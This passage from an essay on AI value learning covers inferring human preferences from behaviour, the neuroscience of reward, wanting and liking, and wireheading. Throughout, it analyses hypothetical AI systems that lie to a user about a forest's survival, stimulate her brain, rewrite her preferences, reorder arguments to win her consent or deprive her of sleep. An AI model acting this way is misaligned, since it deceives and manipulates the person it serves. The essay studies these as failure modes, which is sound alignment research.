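An AI that accepted the second reading would do anything except protect the forest. An AI that accepted either of the last two would have no reason to prefer one action to another. Under the fourth reading, this is because Anna's policy covers every situation, including those in which an AI has drugged or deceived her, so she always follows it and always gets her reward.

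Choosing the simplest hypothesis, as scientists usually do when they have too many, doesn't help here. Suppose the shortest program for Anna's behaviour is a million bits long. A very short program can recover her behaviour from any planner and reward that fit her, by applying the planner to the reward, so no such pair can be much shorter than a million bits. The fixed-habit reading consists of her behaviour plus an instruction to ignore the reward, which might add a few hundred bits, so it is among the shortest readings. A similar argument covers the fourth reading. The anti-rational reading is about as long as the rational one, because two minus signs are enough to turn a planner and a reward into their opposites.

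These results assume a programming language in which such simple operations are short. Someone could design a language that makes the right answer short, but they would need to know the answer first. The results hold under some other measures of simplicity. Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the degenerate readings. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the standard degenerate readings, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that others can be built that divide the complexity in any proportion.

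They conjecture, with some evidence but no proof, that the right reading is more complex than the degenerate ones. The right reading has to specify how biased Anna is in every situation, and people know very little about this. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Correcting for this bias in Anna would require knowing how strong it is in her, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and participants in a study of a famous gambling puzzle disagreed about which choice was rational. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If this makes the right reading even 1,000 bits longer than the fixed habit, a simplicity prior will all but rule it out. The conjecture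 seems plausible, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because an AI that can't tell a goal from its opposite is useless even if the conjecture is false.

This problem differs from two already known in inferring goals from behaviour. The first is that behaviour can't distinguish a reward function from the same function doubled or with a constant added, which is harmless because the best actions stay the same. The second is that several goals may recommend the same actions in one environment. Watching a rational agent in more environments can separate these goals, but this may not help if the agent may be irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann derive a measure of the danger from an earlier result about corrupted reward signals. Whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits Anna's behaviour would make its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

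Simplicity has served physics well, even though the same trick works there. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions, and a degenerate division, about as short as the real one, has "laws" that produce the actual history whatever the starting conditions were. A physicist who only wants to predict what will happen can use either division, because both give the same answer. But an AI meant to help Anna needs the correct division, because it will act on one half of it.

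### What the three rules assume

All three rules avoid the anti-rational reading by giving it little or no weight. Oesterheld assumes that the chooser is approximately rational. Ku's ranking favours decision algorithms whose choices serve their preferences. In PreDCA, the goal of losing the forest scores badly because almost any random policy would achieve it at least as well as Anna's does. If Oesterheld gave equal weight to anti-rational choosers, who pick whatever structure serves their goal worst, Anna would be as likely to want the forest gone as to want it to survive.

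We can reasonably assume that people are better than that at getting what they want, but we can't derive this assumption from their behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions because these premises determine which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that facts about what is the case cannot establish what ought to be.

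An AI that assumes approximate rationality will also tend to mistake regular errors for preferences. Suppose Anna gives most of her money to a charity with beautiful photographs in its leaflets, although it protects less forest than a duller charity would. The AI could attribute a single donation to chance, but if she gives this way every year, an AI that expects her mistakes to be random will conclude that she cares about photographs. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues which found that repeated errors distort this kind of inference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and rejects the idea that preferences are basic to alignment, including the thesis that maximising a utility function is a good approximate description of human decisions.

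Assuming rationality may not even exclude all the degenerate readings. Consider a utility function that gives 1 to a history if Anna's brain is built exactly as it is and the forest is later cut down, and 0 to every other history. A rational chooser with this goal would be almost certain to pick her brain, since any other would guarantee a score of 0. Oesterheld expects the prior to eliminate goals like this one, because they have to contain a complete description of the brain. But *u*₁ is also penalised, because although its description is short, a chooser who merely wanted the forest to survive would be extremely unlikely to pick exactly Anna's brain. The two penalties are roughly equal, for the same reason that the fixed-habit reading is so short. The ranger example doesn't show this, because it compares only two goals and looks at only one habit.

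### Looking inside the algorithm

Armstrong and Mindermann proved their theorem about behaviour, but with a model of the brain, we can also examine how the behaviour comes about. They discuss this possibility using a poker example. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds both of the remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. Two goals that are exact opposites in this hand could each explain her call. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he probably will.

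If Alice is a computer program, one can read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The code seems to show which Alice wants money and which wants Bob. Two programs can behave identically but have different code, so the theorem about behaviour doesn't apply to someone who can read their code.

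But this reading depends on the variables' names. The second program compares a number called "P_win" with one half, and if that number tracked Alice's chance of losing, she would be playing for money after all. Armstrong and Mindermann say that looking inside helps only if one is confident that the symbols mean what they seem to mean. A brain has no variable names, so somebody has to say which pattern of activity is an estimate, what it estimates, and which pattern marks an outcome as good.

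The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. Byrnes guessed that the answer would be no, unless one also had a function that takes a snapshot of the brain and returns its beliefs, preferences and biases. Ku tries to define such a function in the first stage. The brain's wiring restricts the function more than behaviour would, because the function has to fit every step from input to action. But the preference for charity is still a normative assumption, and the brain's states can't count as beliefs and desires without it.

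A perfect model of Anna's brain lacks this information even though it can reproduce her statement that she wants the forest to survive. The AI still needs a reason to treat that statement as a report of her preferences rather than as a habit or something she says to please her friends. People make such judgements about each other all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions beyond simplicity, which they didn't learn from observation. If these assumptions are in the brain, an AI could in principle copy them from there, but somebody would first have to tell it where to look.

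One natural assumption is that people imagine possible outcomes and mark some as better than others, and that these marks are their preferences. Neuroscientists might one day be able to find the marks. But if Anna is thinking about what a logger wants, her brain contains a model of the logger, including marks for the outcomes he would like, and the AI must not mistake those for her own preferences. It would also need to know whether a reflex expresses a preference, and what to do about marks that Anna disowns. A person who knows that an irrelevant number has influenced her may call the influence a mistake, but a commenter on Ku's outline observed that "one person's bias may be another person's taste".

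In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong restates the difficulty more simply. A person's preferences and biases together contain more information than their behaviour does, even their behaviour in every possible situation. Normative assumptions have to supply the extra information. He wants to use as few of them as possible, and suggests that an AI which already understood human concepts might need only a brief pointer to the right ones. That is easier to imagine now that language models have been trained on so much of what people write about each other's motives and mistakes. But cultures would still disagree, and a person's judgements could still change after an argument, so the pointer would still have to specify whose concepts to use.

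PreDCA and similar methods choose the model of a person that best explains the behaviour and looks most like an agent. *Finding goals in the world model* makes the related objection that people may not want an AI to model them that way. To respect their wishes, the AI would have to revise its choice of model using what it has learned about their preferences. It might then keep two models of Anna, one for predicting her and one for deciding what she wants. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* draws the same distinction, between treating people as agents to predict them and doing so to find out what to satisfy. The predictor from the previous stage was built only for prediction, and the best description for prediction need not be the best one for satisfying people.

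The choice of assumption determines whether wireheading looks like a success. Before the AI does anything, Anna acts to protect the forest. After Rewrite, she acts as if she wanted things exactly as they are. Armstrong and Mindermann show that more than one reading fits this pattern. On one reading, Anna has wanted the forest to survive all along, and the AI has merely broken the connection between her goal and her actions, so Rewrite scores 0.1. On another, she is rational throughout and has a single, peculiar preference that the forest survive if nobody tampers with her and that things stay as they are if somebody does. Rewrite then scores 1, against 0.6 for Protect. Most people would dismiss the second reading at once, but they would be relying on a normative assumption that the AI lacks unless somebody puts it in.

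An assumption precise enough to put into an AI would have to name something in the brain. "Whatever marks an outcome as good" is too vague, because the brain has partly separate systems for wanting a thing and for enjoying it, and the phrase could refer to either.

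## Choosing which brain signal counts as preference

Any of four things in the brain might be what marks an outcome as good, and they can differ in a smoker. Suppose Anna smokes. When nicotine reaches her brain, it sets off a *reward signal*, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to it. Her brain also learns to predict these signals, so it gives a full packet of cigarettes a *value*, which is an estimate of the reward to come. Neuroscientists call the packet's pull on her *wanting*, and they call the pleasure she gets from smoking *liking*. After 20 years, she may feel a strong pull towards cigarettes but get little pleasure from them. An AI that treated wanting as her preference would keep her supplied with cigarettes, but one that treated liking as her preference might not.

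### Reward, value and the prediction error

Reinforcement learning gives reward and value exact meanings. The value of a situation *s* is the total reward a learner can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

V(*s*) = expected value of *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₁ is the next reward, *r*₂ the one after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how quickly future rewards lose weight. The learner doesn't know V and has to estimate it. Each time it moves from *s* to a new situation *s*′ and receives a reward *r*, it can check its estimate:

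δ = *r* + γV(*s*′) − V(*s*)

V(*s*) is the reward the learner expected, and *r* + γV(*s*′) is an estimate based on more information, because it includes the reward the learner actually received. Subtracting the first from the second gives the temporal-difference error, δ. The learner adds a fraction of δ to V(*s*) to correct it.

Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets juice worth 1, with γ at 0.9 and no reward after that. At first the light has a value of 0, so the juice produces an error of 1. After many rounds the value of the light has risen to 1, and the error at the juice is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The monkey still can't predict when the light will appear, so the error at the light is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. If the juice fails to come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

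Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out in 1997 that dopamine neurons in monkeys follow this pattern. Dopamine is a chemical that cells in the midbrain release in many other parts of the brain. At first, the neurons fired in a burst when unexpected juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned that a cue predicted the juice, the neurons fired at the cue instead, and they paused if the juice failed to arrive on time.

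Later work showed that the bursts can cause learning. A rat normally learns little about a new cue if an old one already predicts the sugar, because there is no error to learn from. In 2013 Steinberg and colleagues activated rats' dopamine neurons just as the sugar arrived, and the rats learned about the new cue anyway.

Neuroscientists still disagree about what dopamine does. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, concluded that it makes rewards motivating but carries neither pleasure nor reward learning. Berridge (2012), in *From prediction error to incentive salience*, added that most computational models cover only learning, although motivation controls behaviour more directly. In 2022 Jeong and colleagues argued from recordings in mice that dopamine helps the brain search backwards from a reward to its likely cause, and that this account fits the data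 better than the prediction-error formula. Qian and colleagues replied in 2025 that the formula does fit such data if the model represents the animal's situation correctly. So a burst of dopamine in Anna's brain could reflect surprise, motivation or a search for causes, and an AI would need to know which.

Even if the error formula is right, δ would be a poor goal because a good thing that Anna can rely on produces no error. An AI could keep δ high by letting her believe that loggers had felled the forest, then telling her it was still standing. Once she had learned to expect the good news, the AI could find a new way to surprise her.

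Value looks more promising, because it concerns the future and covers everything Anna has learned to care about. But V depends on what situation she thinks she is in, so false evidence that the forest is safe raises it as much as true evidence would. An AI that maximised V would therefore have no reason to avoid Deceive. *Human preferences as RL critic values* discusses whether V could define preference. One participant accepts that V may capture how good things seem to a person at a given moment, but finds this surprisingly unhelpful for alignment. Another points out that when people act from habit, the brain may not use V until the action is over, if at all.

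### What electrodes did to rats and people

Experiments on brain stimulation give some idea of what an AI would do if its goal were the reward signal. In the 1954 experiment that gave wireheading its name, James Olds and Peter Milner gave each rat a lever that sent current to one of several parts of its brain. Rats pressed most when the electrode was in the septal area, near the middle of the forebrain. They spent 75–92% of the time pressing the lever while the current was on, and mostly stopped when the researchers turned it off. One rat pressed the lever more than 7,500 times in 12 hours. In the 1960s Routtenberg and Lindy gave rats a short daily session in which they could press for food or for current, and some starved because they pressed for current instead of food.

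The current was rewarding by definition, because it strengthened the behaviour that produced it. Many people also assumed that it was pleasant, but a rat can't report what it feels.

Human patients can say why they stimulate their own brains, and their reports are mixed. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist in New Orleans, implanted electrodes in patients under conditions that no ethics board would now accept. In 1963 he described a man with narcolepsy who carried a device with three buttons, each connected to a different place in his brain. The man preferred the septal button, which made him feel as if he were building up to an orgasm. He said he pressed it, sometimes frantically, to try to reach orgasm, but he never did. A second patient, who had epilepsy, most often pressed a button that irritated him. It seemed to bring him close to recovering a memory, and he kept pressing to try to recover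 it.

Heath's best-known patient, a young man he called B-19, pressed the stimulation button more than a thousand times in a three-hour session and protested when the researchers disconnected him. Heath reported that the man felt overwhelming euphoria. Kent Berridge, the neuroscientist who did most to distinguish wanting from liking, has questioned whether this was pleasure, because the published accounts describe the man's sexual arousal and his desire to press again more than they describe enjoyment.

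Portenoy and colleagues published the clearest case in 1986. Surgeons had implanted an electrode in a woman's thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. She discovered that stimulation also produced erotic sensations, though not orgasm. At the worst times she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the stimulator's dial. She repeatedly begged her family to keep the device from her, but soon demanded it back each time.

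This evidence comes from a handful of sick people, treated with crude electrodes by doctors who sometimes had a theory to promote. But if an AI had judged the epileptic patient's preferences by what he pressed most, it would have given him more of the irritating current. The woman's words contradicted her pressing, and an AI that read only the pressing would have kept the dial turned up.

An AI might avoid some of this by using the rule that determines what a brain finds rewarding, instead of the signal itself. The philosopher Patrick Butlin examines this option in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021). He takes a person's reward function to be an innate disposition to treat certain things as valuable for the purpose of learning. Food, sex and some kinds of social contact count in favour of a situation, and injury and illness count against it. People have to learn to value ice cream, books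 and particular friends.

Butlin finds some reason to think that a life that scored highly on this function would be good for the person living it. Such a life would have plenty of food, good relationships and little physical suffering. Progress in learning also seems rewarding, so it would probably include knowledge and skill.

His doubts are at least as strong. In the standard theory, the learner receives the reward signal as an input. But the brain generates its own reward signals, so the learner would be only a part of the brain, and everything else, including the rest of the brain, would count as its environment. Stimulating the brain would then be a perfectly good way to give someone a high-reward life. People also seem to have several learning systems, which may have different reward functions, and if reinforcement learning is a poor model of human choice, there may be no reward function.

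His hopeful case assumes that high social reward requires real friendships. That may be wrong, since *Reward Function Design* argues that the human drives behind social life, morality and self-image respond to a person's thoughts as well as to external events. A convincing enough false friend might then be as rewarding as a real one. Anna's forest raises a more basic difficulty, because nobody is born with a drive to preserve one particular forest, so its survival is not part of her innate reward function. An AI that worked from this function would protect the forest only as a means to things like food and company, which it could probably provide more easily through dinner parties.

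### Wanting without liking

To separate wanting from liking, researchers need a measure of pleasure that doesn't depend on how hard an animal works for something. Berridge used facial reactions. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, and human babies react in similar ways. Berridge and Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the reward circuits of rats. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips as usual when the researchers put sugar in their mouths.

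Mice with a mutation that leaves extra dopamine between their neurons run faster towards a sweet reward than normal mice, but show no more signs of pleasure when they get it. In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein found that stimulating rats' brains with electrodes made them eat greedily but did not make them react to food with more pleasure. If anything, the rats showed more disgust. So the rats in the 1954 experiment may have pressed the lever so often because each burst of current made them want another, and not because they enjoyed it.

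In *Dissecting components of reward*, Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009) describe liking, wanting and learning as separable components of reward. They put "wanting" in quotation marks because it implies less than the ordinary word. It can be unconscious and need not involve a goal or any pleasure, as *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains. According to Berridge and his colleagues' theory of addiction, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more sensitive to drugs and to cues that signal them, so an addict may "want" a drug more and more without liking it more.

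*Dynamic Computation of Incentive Salience* (Tindell, Smith and colleagues, 2009) showed that an animal can even want something it has never liked. The researchers taught rats that one cue meant a squirt of sugar solution into the mouth and another meant a squirt of water about three times as salty as seawater, which rats normally find disgusting. Neurons in the ventral pallidum, part of the brain's reward circuitry, fired strongly at the sugar cue but only weakly at the salt cue. The researchers then depleted the rats' bodies of sodium, a condition laboratory rats almost never experience, and presented the cues again without any liquid. The neurons now fired about as strongly at the salt cue as at the sugar cue, even though the rats had not yet tasted salt while short of sodium.

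Firing neurons are indirect evidence of wanting. In a later experiment by Robinson and Berridge, the cue was a metal lever that slid briefly into the cage. Rats had learned to shrink from the lever, but the first time they saw it while short of salt, they jumped on it and gnawed it.

The error formula alone doesn't predict this. The rats had only ever received bad experiences after the salt cue, so its learned value should have stayed negative until they tried salt again. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* therefore adds a term for the state of the body:

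wanting(*s*) = *r̃*(*r*, κ) + γV(*s*′)

κ stands for the body's present state, and *r̃* is the reward after the model has adjusted it for that state. For hunger, it is enough to multiply *r* by κ. But multiplying by a positive number can't make a disgusting taste attractive, so for salt the model adds the logarithm of κ. If the salt was worth −1 and log κ is 2, the adjusted reward is 1.

Bodily state also affects dopamine. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that when rats with normal sodium levels tasted salt, their dopamine neurons fired less than usual. After sodium depletion, salt made the neurons fire more than sugar had.

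Other experiments seem to conflict with the salt result. Rats that learn to press a lever for a food when they aren't hungry don't press more when hungry unless they have eaten that food while hungry before. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* compares the two findings. A common explanation is that how strongly a cue attracts an animal changes immediately with the body's needs, while an action the animal performs for its outcome depends on what the animal has learned about that outcome. If so, even wanting involves at least two processes, which can conflict.

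An AI that maximised Anna's wanting would be dangerous. It could change κ instead of giving her anything. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* applies the same formula to amphetamine, which makes a sugar cue more attractive without any new learning. Getting what we want also tends to make us want it less, as a meal reduces hunger, so the AI would get more wanting from Anna by surrounding her with reminders of the forest and never letting her feel that the forest was safe.

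An AI that maximised liking would go straight to Stimulate. Researchers have found small "hotspots" in the rat brain, one of them about a cubic millimetre in size, where an injection of an opioid drug makes sugar produce more signs of pleasure. Anna's pleasure circuits would respond to the right drug or current whatever had happened to the forest. (Whether the pleasure would be good for her all the same is a question about welfare.)

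### Sotala's definition

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, tries to use these findings without making any one signal the goal of a value learner, an AI that learns human values and then acts on them. He thinks the usual notion of preference leaves out too much for this purpose, because it treats a person as a black box that takes in options and puts out choices. In one test, three-year-olds could point to a tray of five treats or a tray of two, knowing they would get the other tray. Many pointed to the five treats and so got two. An AI that judged them by their choices would conclude that they preferred fewer treats.

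The black box also hides the reasons behind people's preferences, and an AI needs those reasons when the world changes. American law once held that a landowner controlled the air above the land to an indefinite height. Aeroplanes made this unworkable, and Congress and the Supreme Court limited the right. Sotala suggests they could do so because the limit did landowners little harm and made air travel possible. An AI that knew only that people favoured unlimited ownership could not have worked out that they would accept the limit.

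Sotala's alternative starts from the difference between reward and value. To learn well, a brain must recognise when different situations lead to similar rewards, and he proposes that it uses concepts to do this. He finds a parallel in an AI system that DeepMind trained to play 49 Atari games. In Space Invaders, the system formed similar internal descriptions of screens that had similar value, even when the screens looked quite different.

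He defines human values as concepts that abstract over situations in which a person has received rewards, so that the person comes to value those situations for their own sake. He suggests that the brain records their value at least partly as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with a concept. If Anna spent happy summers among trees as a child, the concept "forest" may have gained a warm feeling that can outlast those summers. This explains how she could care about a forest that no longer rewards her, which an innate reward function couldn't explain.

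Sotala offers several pieces of evidence that affect plays this role. The feelings that high-school students attached to images of healthy and risky behaviour predicted how much they engaged in it. Affect also changes with circumstances, so a familiar street can seem threatening at night. It can spread from one situation to another, much as the error formula passes value back to the situations that precede a given one. For example, someone who is afraid of snakes may start to avoid the zoo, and then anyone who might invite them there. This evidence fits Sotala's view but doesn't rule out others. He admits that the framework is not yet specific enough to make new predictions, and that it doesn't fully explain why people act against desires they endorse.

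He knows that people can want something without liking it, and he chooses liking as the signal of preference. His reason is the intuition that what people like seems closer to what matters to them, while wanting something without liking it is closer to an unwelcome compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture. It gives sensible results for the cigarettes and the woman with the electrode, but the salt-deprived rats are a harder case. They wanted salt before they had ever liked it, and they were right to, since they needed it and turned out to like it. An AI that ignored their wanting until they had liked salt would have withheld it.

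"Liking" is also a slightly misleading name for the signal Sotala uses. Berridge's rats showed pleasure at a taste already in their mouths, whereas Sotala uses the affect attached to a concept, which Anna can feel when she merely thinks about an outcome. If an AI tried to increase that affect, it would stimulate her brain. It could instead rank outcomes by her feelings about them, and she may feel warmly about the forest surviving but cold about having a wire in her head.

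Sotala mostly intends preference to mean the brain's ranking of outcomes. His value learner would first identify a person's sources of reward, then map their concepts and the affect attached to each. It would use this map to rank possible outcomes roughly as the person's brain does. If it was unsure about a scenario, it would predict how much reward the person would get from living in it, and use this to work out how they would come to value it.

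That last step is dangerous. If the AI predicts Anna's life with the electrode, it will find that she receives enormous reward and has come to value the current above everything else. By this test, Stimulate easily beats Protect, and Rewrite may also do well.

As a safeguard, Sotala adds a second test, based partly on Christiano's idea of an AI that does only what its user would approve of. The value learner uses the person's values to evaluate its own actions as well as the outcomes. If the person, judging by those values, would not approve of the AI rewriting their brain, the AI must not do it. Sotala mentions only rewriting, but the same test applies to the electrode. If Anna would reject it by her current values, the AI must not choose Stimulate, however much she would enjoy it afterwards.

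So his definition doesn't block Stimulate, but the approval test does, for anyone who objects to it. That protection fails if the person is persuaded to stop objecting. Sotala accepts that people may reach different conclusions depending on the order in which they consider the arguments, and he would even let the AI nudge them towards values that are easier to satisfy, if their present values permit it. An AI with a good model of Anna could look for an order that leads her to approve of the electrode. To prevent this, the rule would also have to cover the persuasion, and Anna would need to have a view about being persuaded in this way.

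### Refusing the electrode and craving it

Sotala's test works only if people can dislike something that they would find intensely rewarding. Byrnes explains how this is possible in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. He pictures the brain as an agent with desires and a demon that edits them. The agent imagines the results of various plans and picks the one that its present desires favour. The demon doesn't understand the world. When a reward doesn't match how desirable the agent found the situation, the demon adjusts the desires to reduce the mismatch, usually by changing how attractive the agent finds whatever it was thinking about. The desires correspond to learned value, and the demon to the process that updates it using δ.

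The agent can't run its reward function on an experience it hasn't had. Anna may read the research on electrodes and correctly predict that one would give her more reward than she has ever had, but this belief about her brain doesn't automatically make her want the electrode. In Byrnes's example, a child learns to want sweets because eating them predicts reward. Years later, the same person learns that certain brain signals predict that reward equally well, but doesn't start to want the signals. The thought of sweets already predicts the reward, so there is no prediction error to learn from. Steinberg's rats ignored the new cue for the same reason, until the researchers activated their dopamine neurons.

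In the forest case, suppose that Anna's present desires give a weight of 1 to the forest's survival, as before, and 0.2 to feeling wonderful. Protect scores 0.6 and Stimulate scores 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so she refuses stimulation. If the AI stimulates her anyway, the reward is far greater than her brain predicted, and her brain attributes it to the electrode. Suppose this raises the weight on feeling wonderful to 2. Stimulate now scores 2.1 and Protect still scores 0.6, so Anna asks for more current. Both times, she chooses according to the desires she has at that moment. An AI that consulted her only afterwards would conclude that it had done well, so a scheme also needs a rule about cravings that the AI has created.

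*Reward is not the optimization target* similarly argues that reward shapes an artificial agent's thinking during training, and that we shouldn't treat it as a utility function or assume that the trained agent aims at it. If this is also true of people, reading Anna's reward signal as her utility function confuses what formed her preferences with what she prefers.

Byrnes thinks that nearly everyone has at most a weak drive to wirehead, meaning that they want more reward if other things are equal. A person with a strong drive would care about nothing but reward. But in the example above, Anna would accept the electrode beforehand if she gave more than 0.5 to feeling wonderful, and someone who was depressed or in pain might easily do so.

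He also says that desires are bound to be somewhat incoherent. The same plan can seem attractive or repellent depending on how a person thinks about it. Anna might refuse a plan described as "a wire in my brain" but accept the same plan described as "a safe treatment for worry", and an AI seeking her consent could use the second description.

The salt-deprived rats also don't fit the simple picture, because their wanting changed before any new reward could correct it. To explain this, Byrnes adds a layer in which parts of the brain learn to predict the bodily effects of a plan, such as "this will lead to eating salt", and the hypothalamus and brainstem weight each prediction according to what the body needs. This seems reasonable, but it makes Anna's refusal less secure. An AI could deprive her of food or sleep until she found the electrode attractive, without switching it on.

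People also disagree about why anyone refuses to wirehead. One answer in *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?* is that the brain slowly prunes circuits it doesn't use, so the surviving circuits tend to be those that steer behaviour towards situations in which they stay in use. On this view, our values are such circuits, and wireheading would make them redundant. A commenter objects that there is a simpler explanation, which is that wireheading leaves people weak and vulnerable, so they may lose more pleasure later than they gain now. If that were the whole reason, Anna should accept an electrode once an AI guaranteed her safety and a lifetime of pleasure. The person who wrote the answer describes almost exactly this case and says that such an AI still wouldn't seem successfully aligned. Another participant doubts that most people refuse because of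 any such calculation. That seems right, since people who object to the electrode rarely ask how long the pleasure would last.

A larger problem with using Byrnes's account is that he defines "desire" too broadly for this purpose. His definition includes everything that makes a person do one thing rather than another, even the inability to resist another cigarette. This works well for explaining behaviour, as he intends, but a scheme that satisfied all of Anna's present desires would still buy her the cigarettes. Deciding which desires count would require another normative assumption.

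An AI would also have to find the desires in a model of the world that has no labels. *We need a field of reward function design* lists this among the reasons to doubt that an AI can simply infer what people want and want the same things. Suppose the AI finds a pattern of activity in Anna's brain that, whenever present, makes a plan attractive to her. The pattern appears both when she thinks about the forest surviving and when she thinks about hearing that it has survived. The AI needs to know which of these she wants, because Deceive would give her only the second.

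## Making preferences refer to the world and not to experience

As long as Anna's information is accurate, a wish that the forest survive and a wish to hear that it has survived lead to much the same behaviour. With either wish, she might read the reports, phone the ranger and give money. But an AI that controls what she hears could satisfy the second wish without the first by falsely telling her that the forest has survived. A scheme's protection against wireheading therefore depends mostly on distinguishing the two wishes.

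### Three measures of success

Oesterheld scores Anna's welfare by whether her preferences are in fact fulfilled. The satisfaction measure is

U = Σ P(*u* | *a*) · *u*(*h*)

Here *a* is Anna's brain at a particular moment, and P(*u* | *a*) is the degree to which a goal *u* counts as hers according to his rule. *h* is the true history of the world, including everything Anna will never learn about. The formula multiplies how well *h* fulfils each candidate goal by that goal's weight, P(*u* | *a*), and adds up the results.

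In his later paper, Oesterheld changes one term to get the belief measure:

H = Σ P(*u* | *a*) · E[*u*(*h*) | *a*]

E[*u*(*h*) | *a*] is the average value of *u* over all the histories that contain a brain in exactly this state, weighted by probability. The idea is that a brain usually gets into a given state by learning something. If brains like Anna's mostly occur in histories where the forest is standing, she ought to believe that it is standing. The formula assigns her that belief even when it is false.

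The pleasure measure, P, is the intensity of pleasant feeling, and it has no comparable formula. Oesterheld notes that hedonists usually define happiness as raw pleasure, "whatever that is".

The table scores three of the four actions in the forest case, using invented values for P. (Rewrite changes the brain from which the scheme reads *u*, so it needs a rule of its own.)

| Action | U (forest survives) | H (her brain indicates that it survives) | P (she feels pleasure) |
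|---|---|---|---|
| Protect | **0.6** | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Deceive | 0.1 | **0.95** | 0.7 |
| Stimulate | 0.1 | 0.1 | **1.0** |

The AI doesn't know the true history in advance, so its U score for an action is the forest's chance of survival. Under Protect, Anna learns what really happened, so H averages 0.6, the same as U. Under Deceive, her brain is full of evidence that the forest is safe, and most brains like that belong to people whose forests are safe, so H is high. Under Stimulate, her memories are unchanged, so H stays at 0.1.

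A different action maximises each measure. Maximising H rules out the electrode as firmly as maximising U does, but it leads to the lie. Philosophers disagree about whether H or P is the better account of welfare, but an AI that maximised either would abandon the forest.

Choosing U isn't enough to save it, because U inherits any mistake in P(*u* | *a*). Suppose the scheme gives a weight of *w* to *u*₁, the goal that the forest survive, and the remaining weight to *u*₂, the goal that Anna feel that it is safe. Deceive really does fulfil *u*₂, since all that *u*₂ requires is a feeling. If we use the H column as the score for that feeling, we get:

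Protect: 0.6*w* + 0.6(1 − *w*) = 0.6

Deceive: 0.1*w* + 0.95(1 − *w*) = 0.95 − 0.85*w*

Deceive wins when *w* is below about 0.41. Anna's habit of paying a ranger to check good news led to a weight of 0.8 on the forest, and at that weight Deceive scores only 0.27. But that calculation gave both goals the same prior. If *u*₂'s description were three bits shorter than *u*₁'s, the weight on the forest would drop to a third, Deceive would score 0.67, and an AI faithfully maximising U would lie to her.

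The 0.95 for Deceive also assumes that deception is rare. Suppose the forest is certainly standing when a brain reaches this state honestly, and has a 0.1 chance of standing when the brain reaches it through deception. Then 0.95 means that about one in 18 of the histories leading to this state is deceptive. If half of them were, H would fall to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, which is lower than Protect's score in the table.

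This is not a reliable safeguard. If the AI's forgeries are good enough, they leave Anna's brain in the same state as honest good news does, so widespread deception also reduces the value of honest news to 0.55. Protect produces good news 60% of the time, so its score falls to about 0.33, and Deceive again scores higher.

H also differs somewhat from what Anna believes. Oesterheld points out that the formula uses everything one could infer from the brain's physical state, and people can't consult all of that. Anna might remember a forged photograph in which the shadows fall the wrong way. A perfect analyst of her memory could tell that the forest was probably gone, so H would be low, although she noticed nothing and is content. People also misuse the information they do have. In Oesterheld's example, Bob knows accident statistics that imply a 0.01% chance of dying in a car crash next year.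 Like most drivers, he thinks he is better than average, and he puts his own chance at 0.0001%, so he is happier than the formula implies.

Oesterheld suggests it may be better to look for beliefs in the algorithm the brain runs than in the brain's physical state. That would bring H closer to what Anna thinks, but it would also make H easier to exploit, because the AI would only have to fool Anna and not the perfect analyst.

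### How a thought comes to be about a forest

To write down *u*₁, somebody has to specify which part of the world is the forest. Anna's brain represents the trees only through cells that are active when she thinks about them. In the first stage of Ku's proposal, the program finds a decision algorithm made of symbols without meanings, and the second stage has to supply the meanings.

Ku begins with sense data, such as the experience of a patch of green, each of which refers only to its own occurrence. The program then builds all other content from sense data using logical structure (words like "and" and "not") and causal structure ("the cause of"). Anna's thought of the forest might come out as something like "the common cause of the green I saw, the smell of pine and the ranger's reports". Looking for a common cause helps to pick out the forest rather than the light that entered her eyes,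 because the light caused her to see green but didn't cause the smell.

On this account, a very simple system refers only to its own sensory states. A brain refers to something outside itself if we can explain its workings and behaviour better by taking its thoughts to be about the cause of its sensations than about the sensations themselves. Anna seems to pass this test. When she learns that a photograph is a fake, she stops relying on it, although it looks the same as before. That is hard to explain if her thoughts are only about how things look.

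What "the forest" refers to depends on the details of the construction. If it means whatever causes sensations like these, then under Deceive it refers to the AI's screens and loudspeakers, which are in excellent condition, so *u*₁ is satisfied. If it means whatever caused the particular things Anna saw on her walks ten years ago, it refers to the trees. Both meanings fit Ku's theory. The program would have to choose between them by how well each explains Anna's reasoning, and her reaction to fakes favours the second.

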